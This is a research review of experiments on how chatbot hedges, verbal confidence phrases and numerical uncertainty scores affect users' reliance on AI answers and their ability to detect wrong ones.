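First-person hedges significantly lowered users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions, but these were not significant. A direct comparison of the two hedged groups found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so the results do not show that first-person wording works better.

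In this experiment, people without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest. Compared with them, people who saw AI answers without hedges were about 10 points less accurate, and first-person hedges restored about 9 of those points.

### How a random hedge can raise accuracy

The most likely explanation is that hedges prompted people to check the AI's answers. Checking helped because people's own research was right 74% of the time and the AI only 50%. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They also relied on the AI's answer less often when it was hedged (57.4% against 73.2%). In their comments, 13 people in the two hedged groups said the system's uncertainty had led them to search, and 11 said it had led them to the links in the answer.

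Web searches can't explain the whole gain. The first-person group searched on about 8 more questions in every 100 than the plain group. If each extra search replaced an answer right 50% of the time with one right 74% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 2 points, not 9.

Some participants may have checked the links instead, but how many is unclear. Participants in the three AI groups said they used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One explained that a link's title was sometimes enough.

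Others may have read the answer more carefully. One question asked whether the allergy drug Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort. The system said no, then explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort contains a steroid. Anyone who read past the first sentence could have caught the mistake without searching.

The way the researchers added the hedges may also have encouraged careful reading. Plain answers began with "Yes" or "No", and the hedge replaced that word. When the question was whether the drug dupilumab was approved for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis, readers of the hedged answer had to compare two approval dates to work out that the system's answer was "no". Some of the effect could therefore come from the missing "Yes" or "No" rather than the expressed doubt.

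Expressions of uncertainty may also lead people to ask the model more questions. In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), a Chinese study of the "dual effects" of expressing uncertainty, 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a language model. Highly uncertain statements lowered their trust in the information but lengthened their conversations, which the study interprets as information seeking. Asking the same model more questions is a much weaker check than consulting another source.

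### Right and wrong answers separately

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. Because the questions were yes-or-no, their accuracy figures convert directly into acceptance rates. (All these percentages are estimates from statistical models, so the separate rates don't average exactly to the overall ones.)

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
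|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| No AI (own answer matched the AI's) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

Users who saw first-person hedges accepted far fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Their error detection improved even though the hedges contained no information about where the errors were. That information must have come from searches, links, a closer look at the answer, or something similar. The gap between how often people agreed with the AI's right answers and with its wrong ones was even wider among those who never saw its answers, so outside sources were good enough to produce this result.

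The experiment therefore shows that hedges can make people more careful, and that careful people can find errors if they have a good way to check. It can't show whether people can use hedges to tell which answers are wrong. To test that, researchers would have to compare random hedges with the same number of targeted ones, or at least tie the wording to the model's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

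*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) states that reliable confidence estimation "has been shown to enhance trust and task accuracy". Kim and colleagues' experiment is not evidence for this claim, because its hedges were unreliable by design. In that experiment, first-person hedges also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

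Most participants in the two hedged groups (102 of 186) thought the system hedged because it had trouble with the question, for instance because it had found conflicting answers. One guessed that the system had a "certainty variable" that triggered a message when it fell below some level.

### Doubt about one answer or about all of them?

Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows how people reacted to individual hedges:

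| | Right answers accepted, without and with a hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.9% and 89.2% | 56.4% and 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% and 83.1% | 67.2% and 52.0% |

(For the first figure, the paper's running text gives 92.2%.)

In the first-person group, overall accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). Both figures were about 10 points higher than in the plain group, even though the unhedged answers were identical to those the plain group read. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made people more careful with all of them.

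The first-person group agreed with unhedged answers about as often as the plain group agreed with its answers (79.5% against 80.9%), but accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. This pattern is consistent with general wariness leading people to check more, rather than simply to distrust the answers.

Impersonal hedges seem to have worked differently from first-person ones. The group that saw them accepted unhedged wrong answers as often as the plain group did, so its caution did not extend beyond the hedged answers. But it reacted more strongly to those answers than the first-person group did. Its agreement fell significantly, from 84.7% without a hedge to 70.9% with one, while the first-person group's drop from 79.5% to 73.4% was not significant. Accuracy barely changed (69.4% without a hedge and 70.3% with one) because people rejected more right answers as well as more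 wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues did not directly test whether caution spread to unhedged answers. The contrast between the two wordings could easily be due to chance, since each hedged group had fewer than 100 people and there were only four wrong answers.

Even if hedges help by making users more wary in general, a general warning does not seem to be enough. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that the major chatbots already carry such warnings and users still often accept wrong answers uncritically. In the medical experiment, the plain group read a warning before the first question and still accepted two thirds of the wrong answers. A hedge inside the answer may work better because users see it when they are deciding whether to accept the answer.

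Other ways of discouraging reliance have mostly made users more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several interventions and found that they reduced useful reliance along with overreliance. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved appropriate reliance, and only on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The result for first-person hedges, where users accepted fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones, is therefore unusually good, and another experiment should confirm it before anyone counts on it.

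### Plain answers sound confident

Most chatbot answers contain no hedge, so it matters how people interpret plain answers. Zhou and colleagues studied this with an early version of their trivia game, in which players see how an AI agent's reply begins but not the answer. Each of the 25 players saw 106 openings, attached to questions about obscure capital cities. Players relied on 89.4% of confident openings, 86.3% of plain ones and 9.5% of hedged ones. They evidently took a plain opening as a sign that the agent was sure.

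Players disagreed more about phrases in between. They relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "It's very likely it's" 56%, so they were split roughly evenly on all three. With 25 judgments per phrase, each figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

Hedges reduced reliance by 77 points in this game and by only 6 to 14 points in the medical experiment. Differences between the two studies could explain most of this gap. Zhou and colleagues' players could judge only by the phrase, and they could say they would look up the answer without having to do it. Many of the hedges were also very strong, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Kim and colleagues' participants saw a complete answer with an explanation and links, and checking it took time. Everyday use is closer to the medical experiment, so the smaller effect is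 probably the better guide.

Zhou and colleagues also ran three longer versions in which players saw the answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Each version had 25 new players:

| How the agent used its phrases | Good decisions while some phrases were misplaced | Good decisions when all phrases were accurate |
|---|---|---|
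| Confident when right, hedged when wrong | – | 97% |
| Same, but confident on 5 wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Same, but hedged on 5 right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

These versions test discrimination, because the hedges did mark the errors. Players used them almost perfectly, though removing the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out spammers raised the scores. Five confident wrong answers did lasting damage, while players recovered fully from five hedged correct answers. This is a reason to prefer too many hedges to too few, at least when the hedges are otherwise accurate.

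When hedges were accurate, players needed only about 20 rounds to learn what the phrases meant. They would presumably also learn that random hedges mean nothing, and might then stop checking hedged answers. Kim and colleagues' participants answered only eight questions and got no feedback along the way, so their benefit might not last through weeks of ordinary use.

### The Codenames study

Another experiment suggests that the amount of expressed uncertainty matters too. Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue points to several words on a board, with help from a language model. Participants saw high, medium or low verbalized uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the model was more or less accurate.

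The researchers describe medium uncertainty as "expressed in plain text", in contrast to phrases such as "I'm sure that" and "It could be". The medium condition, which had the best results, may therefore have contained no expression of certainty or doubt. If so, the study is evidence against both indiscriminate hedging and indiscriminate confidence, and doesn't show that chatbots should hedge moderately.

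The game also measures the joint performance of person and model, which can improve without the person getting better at spotting bad suggestions. Because the level of uncertainty varied between participants and not with the quality of each suggestion, the wording could not have helped anyone identify the wrong ones.

### If the model were right 95% of the time

A half-wrong system is close to ideal for hedges that merely make people careful, because every second answer deserves rejection. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer makes the user right and rejecting a right one makes the user wrong. Suppose that the model is right with probability *a*, and that a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *G* points and of right answers by *L* points. The user's accuracy then changes by

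$$(1-a)\,G - a\,L$$

which is positive only if *a* is below G/(G + L). For first-person hedges, the within-group figures give G = 8.4 and L = 3.7, and the break-even point is a model that is right 69% of the time. For impersonal hedges, G = 15.2 and L = 11.7, and it is 57%.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Effect of a random first-person hedge on accuracy | Effect of a random impersonal hedge on accuracy |
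|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.4 points | +1.8 points |
| 70% | −0.1 points | −3.6 points |
| 95% | −3.1 points | −10.4 points |

This calculation leaves out any extra care users took with the unhedged answers. The comparison between groups is more favorable to first-person hedges, since it showed no loss on right answers. If that held for a model that is right 95% of the time, the 14.8-point drop in wrong answers accepted would apply to one answer in 20 and raise accuracy by 0.7 points. First-person hedges could therefore plausibly produce anything from a very small gain to a moderate loss. Users would probably also react less to hedges from a system they had rarely caught in a mistake.

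Checking would also become much less efficient. If such a model gave 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong, and random hedges on half of all answers would mark 500 answers, including 25 of the errors. A user who checked every hedged answer would make 20 checks for each error found, compared with two in the medical experiment. Even hedges as weakly targeted as those that Sadi and colleagues measured would reduce this to between nine and ten checks per error, if models still hedged right and wrong answers at the rates found in that study.

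## What happens when hedges follow the model's own confidence?

Hedges that follow a model's confidence can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, if the confidence itself separates the two. The most direct evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that readers' AUC rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69 when the wording matched the model's confidence. This was still well below the AUC of the models' own confidence.

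The 301 participants, all in the United States, judged answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on ten subjects, and GPT-4o (apparently the smaller GPT-4o mini) gave short answers to trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation. Without seeing the model's own confidence, they estimated the probability that each answer was right.

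One group of 122 people read the models' default explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the model on it.

The other 179 people read explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The wording strongly affected their judgments. For all three models, people rated "sure" answers most likely to be right and "not sure" answers least likely.

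### Matching the words to the confidence afterwards

The people in this second group did not see matched wording. Each question appeared about equally often with each of the three phrases, whatever the model's confidence was. The researchers did the matching later, by choosing which ratings to count. For GPT-3.5, their rule assigned "not sure" to answers with a confidence of up to 65%, "sure" to those above 75%, and "somewhat sure" to those in between. If the model was 46% confident in an answer, they kept the ratings from people who happened to have read "not sure" and dropped the rest. About a third of the ratings survive such a rule, or roughly 13 per person. (The announcement by UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes the wording that people saw as linked to the model's confidence, which is not how the experiment worked.)

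| | AUC of model confidence | Readers' AUC, default explanations | Readers' AUC, matched wording | Readers' calibration error, default and matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.26 and 0.15 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 and 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.17 and 0.11 |

Matching closed about two thirds of the gap between readers and model for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM2.

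These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over every pair of cutoffs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, and only about half of the pairs gave at least moderate evidence of an improvement. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure. Matching the wording to the model's confidence gave AUCs of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM2, again with tuned cutoffs. The improvement seems real, but its size is uncertain.

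Some of the effect may also come from the explanations rather than the phrases. The researchers asked the models to explain why they were not sure, so many of the "not sure" answers included reasons for doubt. Some of these explanations were incoherent. On a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, one version expressed doubt about the right answer and then endorsed a wrong one. A third of the answers in this group had no explanation, but the paper doesn't report their matched results separately, so it is unclear how much a bare "I am not sure" would achieve.

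The mix of questions was also unusual, because the researchers picked them so that every level of model confidence was about equally common. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. This selection does not seem to have exaggerated how informative the models' confidence is, since the AUC on the full sets of questions was similar or higher for two of the models and only slightly lower for PaLM2. But in ordinary use, "not sure" would appear less often and there would be fewer errors to catch. People may also react differently to a rare warning.

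Reducing a model's confidence to three phrases loses information, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was spread evenly between 0 and 100% would have an AUC of 0.83. If it could say only "not sure" up to 50%, "somewhat sure" up to 60% and "sure" above that (the cutoffs for GPT-4o), even a reader who ranked the phrases perfectly would reach only 0.77.

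### Longer explanations persuade

The second group's answers also came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest contained only the answer and the confidence phrase, about nine words. People trusted long answers more than short ones, and short ones more than bare ones, but length did not help them find errors. Their AUC was 0.54 for long answers and 0.57 for bare ones. (Both are below the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations, presumably because this comparison includes all the ratings, and most of the phrases did not match the model's confidence.)

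A developer who adds a long explanation to a hedged answer may undo part of the hedge's effect. Comparing bare answers with short explanations does not isolate the effect of length, because a short explanation adds a reason as well as words. Comparing short explanations with long ones is a better test of length, although many of the long ones also repeated the confidence phrase.

Two other experiments tested whether people accept more answers simply because they come with an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with 25 people in each group. Half of the model's answers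 were wrong in both experiments.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Factual questions, with an explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Exam problems, answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Exam problems, with an argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Exam problems, with the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
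| Exam problems, with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

(The gaps for the factual questions are negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.)

An argument for the answer made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support that contrast very well. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers also grew with one-sided arguments, and it was as large with the model's full reasoning as with arguments for and against. Each rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of 10 or 15 points between the gaps could be chance. People who saw arguments on both sides did, however, accept the fewest wrong answers.

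An explanation can expose an error if it contains something readers can check. In the experiment with factual questions, a few explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

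### Better judgments, same answers

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants judged each of the model's multiple-choice answers and then chose an answer themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them judge the model but made no difference to how often their own answers were right. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have been right more often if they had always chosen the model's answer.

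Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, provide a formula that shows why. Suppose that a user would be right with probability *c* alone, and follows the model only when its confidence makes it the better bet. The user's final accuracy is then

$$c\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr]+\theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr],\qquad r=\frac{\text{logit}(c)-\text{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

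Here θ is the model's accuracy, and *d* is the distance between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Φ(*r*) is the share of right answers that the user rejects, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of wrong answers that the user rejects. The first term therefore covers the questions on which users reject the model's answer and are right themselves, and the second covers the right answers they accept. The AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2), so any AUC gives a value of *d*.

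For a model that is right 55% of the time, like GPT-3.5 on the chosen questions, the formula gives:

| User's accuracy without the model | Final accuracy if the user's AUC is 0.59 | Final accuracy if the user's AUC is 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| 55% | 58.1% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 75.0% | 75.7% |

People without specialist knowledge score about 35% on questions like these. For them, the improvement from matched wording is worth at most one percentage point, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. It is worth nearly four points to someone who is about as accurate as the model. A user who is much more accurate also gains little, because they should rely on their own judgment most of the time anyway. (The formula assumes that users are equally likely to be right whether or not the model is. If the same questions defeat both, the gains are smaller.)

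Li and Steyvers also tested the idea on 110 people, who judged which color was most common among moving dots. An AI assistant gave them its answer and a numerical confidence score. People made better decisions when the score better distinguished the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

### A puzzle with hedges on the errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) directly compared well-placed and poorly placed hedges, using a two-player puzzle. The Helper, a person, sees a target pattern of four blocks. The Worker, played by GPT-4.1, can't see the target but sees 24 pieces, many of them similar. The Helper describes a piece and says where it goes. The Worker then places one and reports back, often just repeating the Helper's description. If two pieces match "the pink spiral piece", the Helper may read only that the pink spiral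 piece is in place, and can't tell that there were two.

The 210 participants read recorded exchanges up to one of the Worker's moves and put themselves in the Helper's position. They could accept the move, ask the Worker to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The Worker was right on only about 36% of the moves. Each participant belonged to one of five groups, which saw the same moves with different information:

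| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 point | 86 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 points | 86 |
| Description, plus hedges placed only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 points | 59 |
| Description, plus hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 points | 57 |
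| Default message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 points | 83 |

With the default message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The precise description, which expresses no doubt, accounts for more than half of the improvement between that group and the group with hedges on errors. It works because people can compare it with what the Helper asked for. Adding the hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People then decided about as well as those who could see the board.

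The researchers placed these hedges using the answer key, which no real model has. But the hedges covered only about half of the wrong moves. A signal that marks half of the errors and none of the right answers has an AUC of 0.75, close to that of the models' confidence in the experiments with matched wording. The users' results were similar too. A gap of 37 points corresponds to an AUC of 0.69, although these users could also use the descriptions.

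People seem to have become more cautious even about answers without hedges, as in the medical experiment with random first-person hedges. The group with hedges on errors accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge than the group that saw only descriptions (37% against 51%), and almost as many right ones (74% against 79%).

### False alarms and missed errors

The fourth group in the table saw hedges that a real system could produce. In a separate request, the researchers had GPT-4.1 divide 100% of its belief among the 24 pieces. They then measured how spread out this belief was, using its entropy:

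$$H=-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece *i*. The entropy is 0 if the model puts everything on one piece and 0.69 if it is torn between two. The researchers added a hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34, which is slightly less than an even split among four pieces.

This rule put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. A hedge on a right move is a false alarm, and a wrong move without a hedge is a missed error. Poelitz and colleagues compared how often people accepted each kind of move with and without the hedging:

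| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted by the group that saw hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge (caught error) | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge (false alarm) | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge (missed error) | 56% | 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The false alarms, which were hedges on correct moves, did the most harm. Without the hedge, people could often tell from the description that these 13 moves were right, and they accepted them 30 points more often than the 29 wrong ones. When all 42 had a hedge, the difference fell to 8 points. The hedges seem to have made people disregard evidence they would otherwise have used well. People also accepted missed errors, the wrong moves without a hedge, slightly more often, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as reassurance. Both findings are tentative, since the researchers did not test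 the false alarms for significance and 13 moves are very few.

As with random hedges, false alarms cost more when the model is usually right. At the Worker's actual accuracy, people who saw only descriptions would misjudge about 44 moves in 100, and those who also saw the model's own hedges would misjudge 46. If the Worker were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates as before, the figures would be 25 and 41. (Some of these misjudgments are cheap, because asking the Worker to explain a right move wastes only a little time.)

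The paper concludes that hedges based on a model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good, which goes beyond its evidence. The group that saw these hedges did worse than the group that saw only descriptions, but the difference in discrimination was not significant (p = 0.14), and the comparison was exploratory. The group did significantly worse than the one that saw hedges only on errors, so the experiment shows that the placement of hedges matters.

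The signal behind the hedges was also nearly useless for identifying errors on these moves. The model's stated belief in the piece it had placed had an AUC of 0.65 across all 554 moves the researchers analyzed, but 0.5, no better than chance, on the moves from which the study drew. Of the 42 hedges, 29 (69%) fell on errors. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on about 27 errors. The condition is therefore closer to a test of random hedges than of hedges that follow a usable signal.

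Random first-person hedges helped people in the medical experiment, where they could search the web for a better answer. In the puzzle study, participants only said what they would do next. Someone who asked the Worker to explain its choice never got an explanation, so the study could not measure any benefit from checking.

Other tests in the same paper suggest why the model's uncertainty predicted its errors so poorly. When the researchers made the Helper's instructions vaguer, the model made more errors and spread its probability over more pieces. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the entropy barely changed. The model often shifted probability from the right piece to a look-alike, which left it almost as concentrated as before. Hedges based on entropy can therefore alert users to unclear instructions but will miss many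 cases where the model confuses similar pieces. Entropy predicted errors only somewhat better for newer models, with an AUC of 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5 on moves they made from images of the pieces.

Users may dislike even well-placed hedges. They rated the smoothness of the exchange at 4.1 out of 5 with the default message, which gave no information about errors, and at 3.3 with hedges placed only on errors. The group that could see the board made similarly good decisions and gave the lowest rating, 3.0. A developer who chose between these versions based on user ratings of the conversation would pick the default message.

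### What practice might change

People who use the same system every day could learn how reliable its hedges are, but neither experiment on wording tested this. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied this kind of learning with numerical confidence scores. They told 200 people how confident an AI system was in each of 50 answers, asked whether the answer was right, and revealed the truth each time. People who saw overconfident scores judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten, about the same as people who saw undistorted scores. In another group, low confidence meant that the answer was probably right. That group improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never really learned the pattern.

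The scores in that experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and people found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. Chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right. With enough feedback, they could probably learn to discount an overconfident model's "sure", as long as its "sure" answers are right more often than its "not sure" ones. Practice could not have made the puzzle Worker's own hedges useful, because it hedged on right and wrong moves at nearly the same rate.

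## Would numbers serve users better than words?

Numbers would probably serve users only slightly better than words. When researchers gave people probabilities in both forms, most preferred to receive numbers but made almost equally good decisions with words. Experiments with AI systems suggest that the format matters less than whether the stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and whether users find out which answers were wrong. None of the experiments below compares words with numbers for the same model's confidence, so all the direct comparisons involve human forecasters.

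### Bids, bets and basketball

Budescu and Wallsten review the main comparisons, several of which they ran themselves. In the first, the 1988 spinner experiment mentioned earlier, Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten had people describe each spinner in both words and numbers. Each person then bid for lotteries, or rated how attractive they were, when the lotteries were described with that person's own best word or best number for a spinner. People won 1.2% more on average and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words, but their bids, ratings and decision times were almost identical in the two conditions.

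This was an easy test for words, because people were reading their own phrases. In 1990, Budescu and Wallsten therefore split the task between two people. A forecaster saw the spinner and described the chance of winning, and a second person, who couldn't see the spinner, bid for the lottery. The average bid and the expected winnings were the same with words as with numbers, but the variance of the bids was 2.44 times as large with words, which makes the standard deviation about 1.6 times as large.

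Erev and Cohen (1990) used more realistic forecasts. Four sportscasters judged the chances of 27 basketball events, such as one player outscoring another. Then 36 students ranked gambles on these events without knowing what the events were, so they had to rely on the forecasts. The students' expected payoffs were well above chance and did not depend on whether the forecasts used words or numbers. A later experiment with forecasts about a video game had the same result.

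Only one decision experiment in the review found that words were clearly worse than numbers. Tsao and Wallsten had people read a forecast and estimate how many times in 100 the event would occur. Words worked as well as numbers when there were two possible outcomes, but worse when there were four. In related experiments, "even chance" best described a probability of 50% when there were two outcomes and 25% when there were four. This could be a problem for chatbots, because most questions have more than two possible answers. A user may not know whether "likely" means that an answer is probably right or only that it is more likely than the alternatives.

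### Why vague phrases cost so little

It is puzzling that words did so well, given how much people disagree about what they mean. Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people turn a phrase into a single number each time they act on it. They consider only the probabilities that the phrase fits well enough, meaning those with a membership μ of at least some threshold *v*. They then pick one of these at random, and the better a probability fits, the more likely they are to pick it:

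$$\Pr(p)=\frac{\mu(p)}{\sum_{q:\,\mu(q)\ge v}\mu(q)}$$

For the invented reader from earlier, whose "probable" fits 77% best, a threshold of 0.5 leaves four values:

| Probability | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the reader picks it | 17% | 27% | 33% | 23% |

These values average 74%. Over many bids, this reader will do about as well as someone who saw "74%", although individual bids will vary more. In a test with ten people, the rule predicted how often they would choose a gamble with a visible spinner over one with a verbal probability. The average deviation was only 0.01 for nine of them, but the researchers had fitted each person's threshold to the same choices.

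The extra variation probably matters more for error detection than for bidding. Picking 68% instead of 77% changes a reader's bid only a little, but it can change whether they check an answer at all. If this reader checks every answer that seems less than 70% likely to be right, they will check about 43% of the "probable" answers, and chance alone will determine which ones. Equal winnings in a lottery experiment therefore do not guarantee equal error detection.

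The format can also change how much weight people give a probability. Budescu and Wallsten conclude from the video game experiment that people give more weight to more precise information. People therefore weigh a numerical probability more heavily against the size of the prize than they do a verbal one.

This may explain a result in *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal* (González-Vallejo and Wallsten, 1992). People often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but then bid more for the second. The 60 decision makers in this study showed the usual inconsistency when probabilities were given as numbers, and significantly less of it when they were given as words. If the same principle holds for chatbots, a user who badly wants an answer to be true may find "probably" easier to disregard than "60%".

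### Speakers prefer words, listeners prefer numbers

Most people would rather express uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers. Budescu and Wallsten report three studies that asked about both:

| Study | Preferred words when informing others | Preferred numbers when receiving information |
|---|---|---|
| Brun and Teigen (1988) | 76% of 66 physicians | 60% of 64 patients |
| Erev and Cohen (1990) | 67% of 21 students | 75% of 36 students |
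| Wallsten and colleagues (1993) | 65% of 442 students | 70% of the same students |

(For Erev and Cohen, the figures are the students who used words without being asked to and those who always chose to see numbers.)

In the 1993 survey, the paradox held for only 35% of the students, who preferred to receive numbers but to express uncertainty in words. Almost nobody had the opposite preferences, so the figures imply that about 35% preferred numbers for both purposes and 30% preferred words for both. Students who preferred words called them more natural, more personal and easier, while those who preferred numbers called them more precise.

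It makes sense for speakers to prefer words, because they often have only a vague idea of how likely something is, and words convey that vagueness. Listeners know that other people use words differently, so they have reason to prefer numbers, which give them a better idea of what the speaker meant. A chatbot's user is the listener, which is an argument for numbers. A chatbot could also offer both by printing a numerical range in brackets after a phrase, which helped readers of intelligence reports.

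People can prefer numbers without benefiting from them. In Erev and Cohen's experiment, most students chose to see numbers even though they earned no more with them.

Vagueness can even be useful to a group. In a 1991 experiment by Erev, Wallsten and Neal, one member of a group described the chances of three events and three others each bet on one. When the group earned more if its members bet on different events, forecasters increasingly chose words over numbers. If thousands of people read the same wrong answer, it might likewise help if "probably" led some of them to check it, though this wouldn't help those who accepted the answer.

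### Are people less overconfident in words?

The psychologist Alf Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people should judge uncertainty better in words than in numbers. People have always talked about uncertainty, but probability theory dates only from the 17th century, so he expected giving a number to take more effort and leave more room for bias. He had 90 soldiers answer 150 political science questions and say in words how sure they were. They seemed better calibrated than people usually are with numbers, but Zimmer didn't compare the two directly.

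Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) showed 21 people 600 statements about geography, demography and history, half of them true. Each person judged how likely each statement was to be true, using numbers in some sessions and a personal list of 11 phrases in others. The two sets of judgments correlated very highly, but people were somewhat more overconfident when they used words.

This difference may partly reflect how people respond to statements they know nothing about. They answered "50%" more often than the equivalent phrase, "toss-up", and the researchers excluded both answers when they measured overconfidence. People with a weak hunch may have answered "50%" in the numerical sessions but chosen a phrase such as "fairly likely" in the verbal ones, so that only their verbal answers were counted. Budescu and Wallsten conclude from this and several other studies that neither format is systematically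 more accurate.

Language models may not follow the same pattern. In the study of seven languages, models' hedges were better calibrated than the percentages they stated on multiple-choice questions. A developer who replaces "probably" with the model's own "85%" may therefore give users a confidence estimate that looks more precise but is less accurate.

### A percentage below the answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested numerical uncertainty from a language model. Their 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four. They could follow links or search the web. One group saw only the answers, and three groups also saw the model's uncertainty in different forms:

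| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.0% | 47.2% | 34.8 points |
| One score for the whole response | 76.8% | 56.3% | 20.5 points |
| A score for each reasoning step | 81.6% | 50.6% | 31.0 points |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 29.8 points |

None of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The single score had the narrowest gap, but the interaction between display and correctness was not significant, so this does not show that the score did harm.

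Overconfidence is not a convincing explanation for why the scores failed here, though Villavicencio and colleagues suggest it as a possible one because models are often overconfident. The wrong answers were labeled "Uncertainty: 42%", 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. The AUC for these seven answers is 0.92, and even if the eighth answer, which was also right, had the highest uncertainty of all, the AUC would be 0.69. Someone who took the labels literally and reversed every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have got five of the seven right, compared with three for someone who accepted them all.

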